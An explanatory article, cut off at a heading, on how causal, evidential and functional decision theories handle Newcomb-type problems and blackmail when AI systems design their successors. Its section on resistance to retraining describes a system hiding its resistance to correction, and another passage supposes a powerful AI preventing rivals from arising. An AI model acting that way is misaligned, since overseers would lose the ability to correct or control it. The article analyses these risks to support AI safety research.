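# Irreversible decision-theoretic commitments by AI systems that design their successors

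## Decision theories, commitments and AI systems that design successors

A decision theory is a rule for picking the best option, given an agent's beliefs and goals. Philosophers have debated such rules for decades as accounts of rational choice. The debate now has practical importance because AI systems help build the next AI systems. A system that plans and acts on its own follows some such rule, at least roughly, whether or not anybody wrote it down. The leading decision theories nearly always pick the same option in everyday tasks, but they pick different options when somebody else has predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction, as often happens when agents threaten, promise or bargain.

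Suppose that an AI system with no hidden aims works as a researcher in a laboratory. It is writing the training plan for the next model, which will negotiate with other companies' software agents. The plan includes several thousand practice negotiations and a marking scheme. In some of the negotiations, the other side has already forecast the model's reply and made its offer, and the scheme gives full marks to answers that treat the offer as fixed and take whatever else they can get. The scheme looks sensible, but it also settles how the next model will treat anyone who predicts it, and probably which threats it will give in to and which promises it will keep once the other side has done its part. Nobody at the laboratory asked for this, and possibly nobody notices. If the new model later writes the training plan for its own successor, it will judge that plan by the rule it already has.

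Laboratories already often use new models internally to advance their research before releasing them, according to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found that AI has not significantly accelerated AI research and development end to end, but that some components of the work are becoming automated while humans remain involved. On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor behind the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term covers AI systems that help scientists design, train, debug and enhance their successors.

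The November interview credits AI with a faster release schedule, which is in some tension with the October finding, though a laboratory can release models more often without its research as a whole speeding up. Neither account describes an AI system designing its successor alone. For now, AI assists human researchers, and it is uncertain whether that will last. CSET finds no consensus among experts on whether AI progress will accelerate or plateau, and warns that new data may not settle the matter because the rival views rest on different assumptions about how AI research works. Under plans for deference, people would largely step back, and AI systems would do nearly all the work of aligning successors and making strategic decisions.

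### Newcomb's problem

The usual way to tell decision theories apart is a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed in print in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already forecast the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. Nothing the agent does now will change what the opaque box contains.

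Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent chooses the act that would be the best news about how things turn out. Learning that one has taken one box is very good news, because it means the predictor probably foresaw it:

- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

So an EDT agent takes one box. An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) chooses the act whose causal effects are best, and it does the sum differently. Call the probability that the opaque box is full *p*. The choice comes too late to affect *p*, so *p* has to be the same on both lines:

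- one box: *p* × $1,000,000
- two boxes: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for every value of *p*, so the CDT agent takes both. The predictor has almost certainly foreseen this, so the agent typically gets $1,000.

With these prizes, EDT favours one box as soon as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time, while CDT favours two boxes at any accuracy. The 99% figure makes the puzzle vivid but is much higher than the puzzle needs. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) uses the lower threshold to describe versions that an experimenter could run today, in which the predictor merely exploits statistical patterns in how people choose.

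*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a third approach. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs. The paper compares this to two pocket calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither influences the other, but if both work, both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, and it makes no sense to imagine the sum differing between them. A good predictor's model of the agent's decision procedure is something like a second calculator. When an FDT agent imagines two-boxing, it therefore imagines a world in which the model also two-boxed and the opaque box is probably empty, so it takes one box.

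EDT and FDT give the same answer here for different reasons, but they disagree on a second puzzle, the smoking lesion. In this puzzle, smoking is harmless, but a certain lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them fatal cancer, compared with 1% of people without the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. On the standard reading, an EDT agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion, though some refined versions of EDT avoid this result. CDT and FDT agents both smoke. Under FDT, the link between the choice and the cancer is only a correlation, because the lesion contains no model of anyone's reasoning.

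### The twin prisoner's dilemma

The same disagreement arises without a predictor. Two agents run the same decision procedure in separate rooms and cannot communicate. Each cooperates or defects and cares only about its own payoff. Each gets +1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets +2 and the other gets −1.

A CDT agent reasons that it cannot affect its twin's choice. Defecting brings 2 instead of 1 if the twin cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the twin defects, so the agent defects. Its twin reasons the same way, and both end with 0. An EDT agent cooperates because its own cooperation is strong evidence that its twin will cooperate too. It would cooperate even with an imperfect twin, as long as the two choose alike more than 75% of the time. At exactly 75%, cooperating and defecting are each worth 0.5 on average. An FDT agent cooperates because the same procedure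 runs in both rooms, so either both agents cooperate and get 1 each, or both defect and get 0.

| Decision theory | How the agent chooses | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | the act with the best causal effects | two boxes | smoke | defect |
| EDT | the act that would be the best news | one box | refrain | cooperate |
| FDT | the best output for its decision procedure, wherever that procedure runs | one box | smoke | cooperate |

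An agent using updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of functional decision theory (FDT), follows the policy that looks best given its starting beliefs, whatever it has learned since. FDT and UDT both belong to logical decision theory (LDT), the family of theories that take into account logical links between decision procedures.

A company can run thousands of copies of one AI model at once, and anyone who holds a copy can find out what the model will do by running it. AI systems are therefore more likely than people to face the situations that look most contrived in the philosophical literature, such as dealing with a perfect twin or with someone who can predict their choices.

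### A dispute without a settled answer

Philosophers disagree about which decision theory is correct, so a researcher who wanted to build in the correct one could not take it from an expert consensus. In 2020 PhilPapers polled 1,785 professional philosophers, of whom 714 skipped the question on Newcomb's problem or did not know the problem well enough to answer. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* reports that 31.19% of the other 1,071 accepted or leaned towards one box, 39.03% accepted or leaned towards two boxes, and 30.81% gave some other answer. (The total exceeds 100% because respondents could endorse more than one option.) Decision theorists lean more clearly towards two boxes, the answer CDT gives, though only 48 answered. According to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a breakdown of the same poll, 73% of them favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one.

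One-boxers argue that agents who predictably take one box end up rich, and Yudkowsky and Soares see nothing unfair in a predictor rewarding people for what they will do. Two-boxers answer that the predictor has offered one-boxers a better pair of boxes, and that everyone, whichever pair they were offered, gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes than by taking one. Neal notes that 57 years of debate have produced no consensus, and he sides with CDT, including in the prisoner's dilemma. But he thinks CDT also favours taking one box when the predictor is nearly perfect. He argues that such accuracy would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts, so participants could not tell whether they were the original or the simulation, and a simulated participant's choice does cause the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty.

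That concession matters more for AI systems than for Neal's human participants, because a predictor can simulate a program by running it, whereas present technology can't simulate a person's thoughts. A CDT agent that takes seriously the chance that it is in a test run would one-box in many of the cases where its critics expect it to fail, provided it cares about what the original receives. It would still two-box against a predictor that had only studied the agent's past behaviour or built a cruder model of the agent.

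Schwarz, who refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal, thinks that the theory gives absurd advice to an agent already in a bad situation. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he grants that one can also ask which decision theory an engineer should choose for an agent that is to do as well as possible over its whole lifetime, but the answer depends on the agent's environment. If somebody is out to punish FDT agents and reward CDT agents, the engineer should build a CDT agent. Schwarz also constructs a case in which nobody rewards or punishes agents for their decision theory. A man is deciding whether to have a child. He knows that it would make him miserable, and he has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT advised against having a child, he would probably not exist. Because he values existing and follows FDT, he has the child and lives a much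 worse life than a CDT agent would.

Schwarz himself proposes keeping CDT and changing what the agent cares about. With the payoffs above, an agent that values its twin's payoff equally with its own gets a total of 2 if both cooperate, 1 if only one defects, and 0 if both defect. Cooperating is then better by 1 whatever the twin does, so a CDT agent cooperates. The agent would still take two boxes in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks this hardly matters because such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. That judgement is reasonable for a world of people, but it may not hold in a world full of programs that other programs can copy and run, where such situations could be more common.

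An engineer who tried to install FDT today could install only an approximation of it, because nobody has worked out a method for one step it requires. To compare outputs, the agent must suppose that a mathematical function returns something it does not return, which is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 equals 7000 and asking what else would then be true. Schwarz notes that Yudkowsky and Soares identify how to do this as the main open question for their theory.

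### Building a successor as a commitment

A commitment is a step that binds an agent's later choices, or those of its successor. Signing a contract with a heavy penalty counts, and so does changing one's own values or decision theory. Yudkowsky and Soares use Newcomb's problem to show what a commitment can be worth. They imagine offering a CDT agent the chance to bind itself to taking one box before the predictor makes her forecast. The agent accepts, because binding itself now causes the predictor to expect one-boxing. On the numbers above, this raises its expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, so it should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to be bound. The agent would reject the same offer a minute after the forecast, because binding itself then would only cost it $1,000. An FDT agent gains nothing from the offer at either time, because it would take one box anyway.

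A successor is an AI system that an earlier AI system designs, trains or modifies itself into. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, call the problem of making a good one "robust delegation". They describe the relationship as lopsided in both directions, because the first agent has complete control over what it builds but the successor is far more intelligent. One open problem they list is how the first agent can get its successor to accept later modifications. The successor will usually have a reason to resist them, because an agent with altered goals would no longer pursue its present ones.

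An agent can bind itself more tightly by building a successor than by making a promise. Someone who has made a promise can still break it when the time comes, but an agent that has built its successor to keep the promise, and handed over to it, no longer has that choice. Other parties may also be able to check the commitment by reading the successor's code, looking at its training records or running a copy to see what it does. That makes the commitment believable, and a commitment influences others only if they believe in it. With present-day neural networks, outsiders learn fairly little from reading the internals and more from running copies.

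A change of decision theory may also be hard to reverse because the system that made it may no longer be running. If the system modified itself, the earlier version is gone unless someone kept a copy. The successor could in principle restore the old decision theory, but it would use the new one to decide whether to do so. Developers today can store old versions, retrain models and withdraw them from service, and as long as they can, a bad decision theory is a defect like many others. It becomes hard to undo once the successor has spread beyond their control, other agents have taken irreversible steps in response to it, or people no longer supervise the work closely enough to spot the defect.

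### Why mistakes of this kind can go unnoticed

Engineers mostly find their errors because something breaks, but a decision theory can be wrong for a long time without anything breaking, partly because the candidates agree on nearly everything. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that CDT, EDT and FDT give the same answers wherever events correlate with the agent's act only because the act causes them. That covers writing code, booking travel and most of what a developer would test, so a successor could pass every such test using any of the three theories.

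Where the theories differ, experience tends to confirm whichever one the agent already has. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent finds the opaque box empty and concludes that it was right to take the other $1,000 as well. An FDT agent finds $1 million in the box and concludes that the money was there because it left the $1,000 behind. The theories disagree about what would have happened had the agent chosen otherwise, which neither agent observes.

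Over many rounds of Newcomb's problem, one-boxers win far more than two-boxers. Two-boxers accept this but deny that total winnings measure good decisions. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) complains that authors often declare one decision theory better than another without defining what it means for a theory to perform well. He proposes comparing the results of enforcing each theory across a whole population, for instance through education or policy. This definition is at least explicit, and a laboratory could adopt something like it for a population of AI systems. Doing so would mean taking a side in the dispute, because the choice of measure largely determines which theory performs best.

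Demski and Garrabrant describe an error that is harder to fix. In their five-and-ten problem, an agent that wants only money can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It knows its own program and decides by searching for proofs about what each choice would bring. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money, it takes the $5; otherwise it takes the $10. The error arises from a statement that one would not expect the agent to be able to prove: "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0."

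Suppose the statement had a proof. The agent would find the proof and take the $5, which makes the first half true. The second half would also be true, because the agent does not take the $10 and logicians count any "if" statement with a false condition as true. So a proof of the statement would guarantee its truth, and the agent can prove this by studying its own program. By Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, whenever one can prove that a proof of a statement would guarantee its truth, one can prove the statement itself. Given enough time to search, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

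Further thought does not correct this agent's error, because the agent deduced it correctly from its own program. Experience does not help either, since the agent never takes the $10 and so never learns what it was worth. Demski and Garrabrant admit that they tilted the example slightly by making $10 the default and $5 the choice that follows a proof. Today's AI systems also do not choose by searching for formal proofs. But Demski and Garrabrant draw a more general pattern from the example, in which an agent that wrongly expects an action to turn out badly avoids it, and so may never get the evidence that would have corrected the mistake.

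## A causal decision theorist builds its successor

An agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) often has reason to build a successor that doesn't. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, show that a CDT agent about to face a problem that CDT handles badly would, if it could, rewrite itself to decide differently. The agent would use CDT to judge the change, so it would fix only the failures that CDT counts as avoidable. An AI researcher with a poor decision theory might therefore repair it only partly in the ordinary course of its work. Logical decision theorists call the design that a CDT agent would produce this way Son-of-CDT.

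### Deriving Son-of-CDT

Suppose that a CDT agent designs its successor on Monday, and that on Tuesday an engineer copies the successor and has the two copies play the twin prisoner's dilemma. Both copies run the design that the agent chose, so its choice causes both moves:

- a successor that cooperates with its copy: both cooperate, and each gets 1
- a successor that defects: both defect, and each gets 0

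The agent therefore builds a cooperator, although it would defect if it had to play against a copy of itself.

Now suppose that the engineer copied the original agent on Sunday. On Monday there are two identical CDT agents in separate rooms, each designing a successor, and on Tuesday the successors play each other. Neither agent can influence what the other builds. As before, a lone defector gets 2 and leaves the other player with −1. Call the probability that the other agent's successor cooperates *q*:

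- build a cooperator: *q* × 1 + (1 − *q*) × (−1) = 2*q* − 1
- build a defector: *q* × 2 + (1 − *q*) × 0 = 2*q*

Building a defector is better by 1 for every value of *q*, so both agents build defectors, and both successors end with 0. Soares and Fallenstein combine the two cases in a single story, in which an agent may rewrite itself once before the copying and once after. Before the copying, it would rewrite itself to cooperate. If it misses that chance, it will turn down the same rewrite afterwards, even though its goals have not changed.

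The same distinction arises in Newcomb's problem. Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* imagines a CDT agent that becomes able to rewrite its own code at 7am and meets the predictor later that morning. If the predictor scans the agent at 8am, the scan will show the rewritten code, so the agent wants its new self to take one box. If the predictor scanned it at 6am, the agent wants its new self to take both. The predictor is equally well informed either way, because it can work out from the 6am scan how the agent will rewrite itself. The agent chooses differently only because, at 7am, it thinks it can still affect an 8am scan but not a 6am one.

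Arbital sums up Son-of-CDT as an agent that follows logical decision theory (LDT) about correlations formed after 7am and CDT about correlations formed before then. A correlation here is anything that links the agent's choice to something the choice does not cause, such as the behaviour of a copy or a forecast based on a scan.

The cut-off does not move as time passes. According to Soares and Fallenstein, a CDT agent would rewrite itself to always choose what looked causally best at the moment of rewriting. If a predictor kept the 6am scan and used it ten years later, Son-of-CDT would still take both boxes and very probably find the opaque one empty. How much Son-of-CDT loses this way depends on who holds information from before the cut-off. For an AI system, there may be many such parties: the company that stored earlier versions, anyone who stole one, and other models that developers trained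 from the same starting point.

### How exact the description is

Not everyone accepts Arbital's summary, and Arbital presents it only as what the algorithm seems to amount to in general. One objection is that a CDT agent builds whatever successor will cause the best results, so it should build one that follows LDT about everything, because that successor would win the million even from a predictor with a 6am scan.

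The objection counts the million as a result of the agent's choice of design, and a CDT agent doesn't. At 7am, the agent assigns some probability *p* to the opaque box being full when its successor arrives, and nothing it builds can change what the 6am scan showed:

- a successor that follows LDT about everything: *p* × $1,000,000
- a successor that makes an exception for old scans: *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000

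The agent expects to gain $1,000 by making the exception. Agents who make the exception nearly always face an empty box, but a CDT agent disregards this evidence, just as it does in the original problem.

A better objection is that the best design depends on which other agents are around. If powerful agents rewarded any program that picked the first option in alphabetical order, a CDT agent would build a successor that did so. There may then be no short formula for Son-of-CDT, only the instruction to build whatever works. The test should also be whether the design can still influence the other party, although the time at which the correlation arose is usually a good guide to that. Suppose the twin copied on Sunday can read the finished successor's code before choosing its own move. The design then causally affects the twin, and the agent might well build a successor that cooperates with anyone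 who cooperates in return.

These corrections change what Son-of-CDT looks like in particular environments, but not the central point that a CDT agent will give up nothing for an outcome it thinks its design cannot cause.

### Retro blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein show how somebody could exploit this, starting from an ordinary case of blackmail. An AI system has grown rich on the stock market. An honest researcher who is very good at predicting AI systems obtains its source code and writes a virus that would crash the market. The crash would cost the researcher and the AI system at least $150 million each. Once released, the virus lies dormant for a day, and the system can stop it only by wiring the researcher $100 million. The researcher is risk-averse and will release the virus only when confident that the system will pay.

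A CDT agent that learns of the virus pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus, but would not have done so if the agent had been certain to refuse. A CDT agent can protect itself by rewriting itself to refuse before the theft, because this changes the code that the researcher will read, and it would even pay for the chance to do so.

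In retro blackmail, the researcher has the system's *original* code, from before any rewriting. The agent knows this, and it can still rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. The researcher uses the original code to work out what the agent will do with that opportunity. Call the probability that the researcher expects payment and releases the virus *r*. A CDT agent takes *r* as given:

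- stay as it is and pay on demand: an expected loss of *r* × $100 million
- rewrite itself to refuse: an expected loss of *r* × $150 million

For any *r* above zero, the agent calculates that it does better by leaving its code alone, so it does. The researcher predicts this, and the agent loses $100 million. Soares and Fallenstein calculate that an agent certain of being blackmailed would pay $49 million to stop somebody else from installing the fix, since the fix would cost it another $50 million.

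A CDT agent would see no benefit in the fix even if it considered it years before the theft, because no later change alters the original code. An LDT agent would notice that the same procedure produces both its decision about the fix and the decision that the researcher derives from the original code. If it installs the fix, the researcher will have expected it to, so there will be no virus.

The researcher doesn't need to be a perfect predictor. Success brings $100 million and a refusal costs $150 million, so a risk-neutral blackmailer would go ahead when more than 60% sure of payment. The example is more sensitive to how the researcher makes the prediction. If the researcher runs the system to predict it, Neal's argument that a CDT agent might be in the predictor's simulation applies here too. Suppose the agent cares about the real system's money and expects the real system to stay as it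 is and pay. Installing the fix then saves $100 million if the agent is the simulation, and costs $50 million if it is the real system and the virus is coming. The agent should therefore install the fix if it thinks there is more than a one in three chance that it is the simulation. If the researcher instead reasoned about the code without running it, the agent would not have this reason to think it might be a simulation.

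Retro blackmail also complicates a natural safeguard, because a retro-blackmailer needs the old versions that developers keep as a backup. Deleting them would protect Son-of-CDT from this threat but remove the easiest way to replace it.

### The ultimatum game

A stronger claim is that an LDT agent could take almost everything from Son-of-CDT in ordinary bargaining, without threatening to damage anything. The example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and neither gets anything if the other rejects the proposal.

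A CDT agent in the second player's seat accepts one cent, because by then the alternative is nothing. If it makes the proposal and knows that the other player will reject anything below $9.99, it offers $9.99. Arbital concludes that an LDT agent that knows a CDT agent's code, and whose own code is known in turn, takes the lion's share from either seat. (Arbital's figure is $9, with offers in whole dollars.)

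Some logical decision theorists argue that the CDT agent won't solve this by building a successor that insists on half. Suppose that the LDT agent has already studied the CDT agent and decided to reject anything below $9.99 from it or from whatever it builds. The CDT agent takes this policy as given. A successor that offered $5 would get nothing, while one that offered $9.99 would get a cent, so the CDT agent builds the one that offers $9.99. The LDT agent's policy is profitable because the LDT agent foresaw this choice. On this argument, Son-of-CDT gets a thousandth of the money, and so does any successor it builds.

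Critics have asked what "whatever it builds" could mean. An agent's actions influence which other agents come to exist, but most of those agents are not its successors in any useful sense. If the LDT agent treats every agent that a CDT agent helped create as a soft target, its targets will include nearly everyone. Some human engineers favour CDT, and some of their ancestors presumably did too, so any AI system those engineers built would be a target, whatever its decision theory.

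Defenders of the argument reply that Son-of-CDT is a specific algorithm, which an LDT agent can recognise by how it decides. That answers the question about ancestry but weakens the argument. If the LDT agent makes its extreme demand only of algorithms that give in, a CDT agent has an ordinary causal reason to build one that doesn't. To remove that reason, the LDT agent has to make the same demand of stubborn successors because a CDT agent built them, and get nothing whenever one holds out. It would also be treating agents differently based on their origin rather than their behaviour, and logical decision theorists usually dismiss problems that do this as unfair when critics use them against LDT.

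A successor could also hide its origin. Suppose the LDT agent can either propose an even split, which everyone accepts, or demand $9.99, which some agents refuse. The demand is worth more on average only if the chance of refusal is below about 49.95%. A successor that could pass for an agent with a different history might therefore get the even split, if the LDT agent thought agents with that history would refuse the demand at least half the time. But hiding its origin makes the successor's own commitments harder to believe.

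A third reply is that the first very powerful AI system might have no rivals. If it gained a decisive advantage and used that advantage to prevent competitors from arising, nobody would be left to make the extreme demand. This is a good answer for that scenario, but it doesn't cover agents that the system can't reach or contact, or a world in which several companies develop comparable systems at about the same time. Some who accept the ultimatum argument would tolerate a CDT system for a limited task, as long as it thought only about things close at hand, was not superintelligent in every field and could not freely modify itself.

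Son-of-CDT could do well against rivals that study it only after it exists. Arbital suggests that a player who thinks $5 is fair should accept lower offers only with a probability low enough that the proposer would earn more by offering $5. The player accepts a $4 offer about 83% of the time, for example, so a proposer who tries to keep $6 averages just under $5. A CDT agent would have good reason to build this rule into its successor, because the rule would cause later proposers to make better offers. Arbital adds that nobody has derived such a rule from first principles, even for two LDT agents.

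The one-cent result therefore depends on an LDT agent that settled on its demand before the successor existed, knows who built the successor, and will stick to that demand even at the risk of getting nothing. This makes it much less robust than the retro blackmail result, where the CDT agent's own reasoning is enough to cause the loss.

### Buying at an expected loss

In both of those examples somebody makes a threat or an extreme demand. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes an offer that a CDT agent is free to decline, and argues that the agent accepts it and loses money on average.

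A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted the buyer would not take. Both of them know that her predictions are right 75% of the time. Whichever box the buyer chooses, it contains money only if she was wrong:

- average contents of the box: 0.25 × $3 = $0.75
- average result for the buyer: $0.75 − $1 = −$0.25

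A CDT agent instead reasons that the seller predicted at most one purchase, so at least one box contains $3. It must therefore give at least one of the boxes a probability of 50% or more of being full. Because it can't influence yesterday's prediction, it values that box at 0.5 × $3 = $1.50 or more, expects a profit of at least 50 cents, and buys it. Once it has paid, it learns from its own choice that the box is probably empty and worth only 75 cents, as it knew beforehand it would. Agents following evidential decision theory (EDT), or most other theories that recommend one-boxing, buy neither box.

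Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The agent knows that it will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday it treats that purchase like any other future event, so it expects to lose 25 cents. It pays the 20 cents, though it could have lost nothing by refusing both offers. An EDT agent would also pay if it expected to be a CDT agent by Tuesday.

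The seller needs very little skill in prediction. Suppose the seller is right only 60% of the time and puts $2.25 in the boxes instead of $3. The CDT agent still thinks that one of them is worth at least $1.125, while the seller pays out 0.4 × $2.25 = $0.90 on average and keeps 10 cents of the $1 price. People are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against people and won 61% more often than it lost. A seller who has a copy of an AI system can predict it even better by running the copy. Unlike Newcomb's problem, which nobody gains by setting up, this offer makes money for anyone who finds a CDT agent.

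#### Replies from defenders of CDT

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, rejects the assumption that a CDT agent should rely on the beliefs it had before deliberating. In his preferred version of CDT, an option must still look best at the moment of choice. Neither box passes this test, because leaning towards a box is evidence that it is empty. Declining also fails, because leaning towards declining is evidence that both boxes are full. Schwarz concludes that the agent should stay undecided. If the seller can't predict how the indecision will end, the agent picks a full box half the time and makes 50 cents on average, which is more than an EDT agent makes. If she can predict it, he thinks the rules of rational choice may not settle what the agent should do.

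His reply works for an agent that is truly unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer anticipate this defence by describing a seller who can observe whether the buyer is choosing at random and, if so, empties the boxes. A CDT agent then has a causal reason not to randomise, so it faces the original problem again. The defence is weaker for software than for people, because a program's random numbers often come from a formula and a starting value, and anyone who has both can reproduce them.

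Other defenders appeal to risk aversion. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, discusses a close variant of the offer, in which an agent can take a sure $40 or one of two boxes that contain $100 between them. The predictor puts all the money in the box she expects the agent to leave, or $50 in each if she expects it to take the sure $40. An ordinary CDT agent never takes the $40, because it always values at least one box at $50 or more. Solomon shows that a risk-averse CDT agent can take it. In his example, the agent squares the probability of doing better than the worst outcome, which makes each box worth only $31.25 to it.

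Under the same formula, the even chance of $3 in Oesterheld and Conitzer's offer is worth 0.5² × $3 = $0.75 to the agent, so it declines to pay $1. But a predictor who is right 80% of the time can still profit by putting in $4.50. The agent then values the more promising box at $1.125 or more and buys it, while she pays out only 90 cents on average. Solomon doesn't claim that risk aversion answers every objection to CDT, and he leaves open whether it is rational.

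Gallow, in *Escaping the cycle*, describes a different sequence of choices that leaves CDT agents poor in the long run. An agent picks one of three boxes and may then pay $60 to swap it for the next one in the cycle. The predictor arranges the contents so that, whatever the agent expects to do, the next box holds $100 more than its own. The agent always pays to swap, and if the predictor is right, it ends up with an empty box and $60 poorer. Gallow grants that this looks damning but urges caution. He compares the agent at different times to separate people who each act reasonably but together ruin a shared resource. Schwarz doubts the comparison because the earlier and later selves share exactly the same goal of making the most money overall. He thinks the arrangement instead favours EDT agents, much as Newcomb's problem does.

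Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider amending CDT so that a buyer can treat several probabilities for each box as reasonable and judge every option by the most pessimistic estimate. The buyer would then decline both boxes but still two-box in Newcomb's problem. They consider this a substantial change to CDT, and they think their example refutes the orthodox version.

If these replies succeed, they show that a careful engineer could build a CDT-like system that resists the offer, but not that a CDT agent would build one for itself. A CDT agent designing its successor before the seller makes her prediction has a causal reason to make the successor decline. An agent designing its successor after the prediction, say on Monday when the seller predicted on Sunday, takes the contents of the boxes as settled. It therefore builds a successor that buys whichever box looks more promising and incurs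 the same loss.

### Why the error need not correct itself

In a funding proposal on Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Chi Nguyen argue that more intelligence does not necessarily lead to a better decision theory. This challenges the usual hope that a sufficiently intelligent system would notice its losses and adopt a better theory. They say that if an agent leans towards CDT and its decisions affect how it or its successors will choose in future, it will want those choices to be CDT-like. They say the same holds for other decision theories, even if the agent doesn't think explicitly about decision theory.

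This is consistent with CDT agents replacing CDT, since they accept the replacement only because CDT approves of it. Son-of-CDT then has no reason to change further. It believes it could never have obtained the money it loses through old scans and stolen code. The essay *Let’s talk about “Convergent Rationality”* suggests an analogy with repeatedly adding 1 to a number, which makes the number larger but never infinite. An agent might likewise keep improving itself without crossing certain limits.

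EDT is sticky in much the same way, but the line falls at what the agent has already learned instead of at what it can cause. Soares and Fallenstein give an example in which a company might be about to suffer a scandal, with a probability of 0.4%, that would cost an AI investor $150 million. An honest researcher knows whether the scandal is coming and can predict the investor perfectly. He sends a letter demanding $100 million only if exactly one of two things is true: there is a scandal, or the investor will pay. Suppose that the investor follows EDT and can redesign itself before any letter arrives:

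- a successor that pays: an expected loss of 0.996 × $100 million + 0.004 × $150 million = $100.2 million
- a successor that refuses: an expected loss of 0.004 × $150 million = $0.6 million

An EDT agent that builds its successor before the letter arrives builds one that refuses to pay. Once the letter has arrived, paying would be evidence that there is no scandal. The agent prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million, so it pays, and it would build a successor that pays. A CDT agent refuses at either time, because paying can't prevent a scandal. Each theory has its own flaw, and an agent that follows either one has no motive to remove the part of that flaw that is already in place.

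Errors could also spread through people. Cooper, Oesterheld and Nguyen point out that most people know little about decision theory and find it much easier to consult a language model than an expert. They also expect most training with several interacting agents to encourage CDT. If early AI systems do lean towards CDT, their opinions could shape those of the people who are supposed to correct them. We can only guess how strong this effect would be, but it means that human oversight isn't a wholly independent check.

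#### Resistance to retraining

Some AI safety researchers worry that a system with long-term goals might behave well during training to stop the training from changing those goals. The same argument applies to a system's decision theory. If a system cares about what happens after training, knows that training will alter how it makes decisions, and believes that the change would make it less effective, it has a reason to resist. It would have this reason even if it shared all its developers' goals, because it would expect the retrained version to serve those goals less well.

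A CDT agent would welcome training that taught it to one-box against predictors who had not yet examined it, but oppose training that taught it to refuse retro-blackmailers. Soares and Fallenstein give an extreme example of such opposition, in which the agent would spend $49 million to avoid a repair.

A system can resist in this way only if it understands both its own training and a fairly obscure difference between decision theories. Such resistance would therefore probably appear later than resistance to changes in goals, when the system would also be better at concealing it. If developers succeed in making AI systems that accept correction in general, those systems should accept correction of their decision theories too. The argument is a reason for developers to check that they do before relying on their willingness to be corrected.

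#### When greater intelligence would help

Greater intelligence would fix the error if the system could judge its decision theory by some standard other than that theory. People sometimes seem able to do this. A philosopher who favours two boxes can read an argument for one, find it convincing and switch, without first calculating whether switching has the best causal effects. An AI system would need the same ability, and the willingness to act on its conclusions even where the change was a loss by its present theory. Its reflection would also have to lead to a better answer, which is far from certain, since expert philosophers still disagree after decades of work. And it would have to reach that answer before it handed control to a successor that lacked the ability, or made commitments that no successor could undo.

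Things could also go well under less demanding conditions, because intelligence helps a CDT agent with everything it can causally affect, including concealing its code, finding better sources of randomness and building a successor that bargains firmly with newcomers. If hardly anyone holds useful information from before the cut-off, Son-of-CDT will do about as well as an LDT agent in its dealings with others, and the remaining error will do little harm.

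Present-day models may also be less rigid than the agents in these arguments. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that a pure CDT agent is impractical, because it would have to know everything about its world and evaluate every possible action. A neural network learns its decision-making habits from text and training rewards, and those habits may not form a single consistent theory. A good argument might persuade such a system, as it does the philosopher. The system could also settle into a consistent version of whichever theory its early training favoured, after which the reasoning about Son-of-CDT would apply to it.

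## An experiment in which training moved a language model towards causal decision theory

A laboratory can unintentionally push a language model from one decision theory towards another. In August 2026, *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner’s dilemmas* reported that a short course of reinforcement learning (RL) on two-player games that never mentioned decision theory made a model 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory (CDT) as the correct theory. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and the training makes its higher-scoring attempts more likely. An AI system teaching its successor to negotiate would probably also use reinforcement learning.

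### Measuring a model's decision theory

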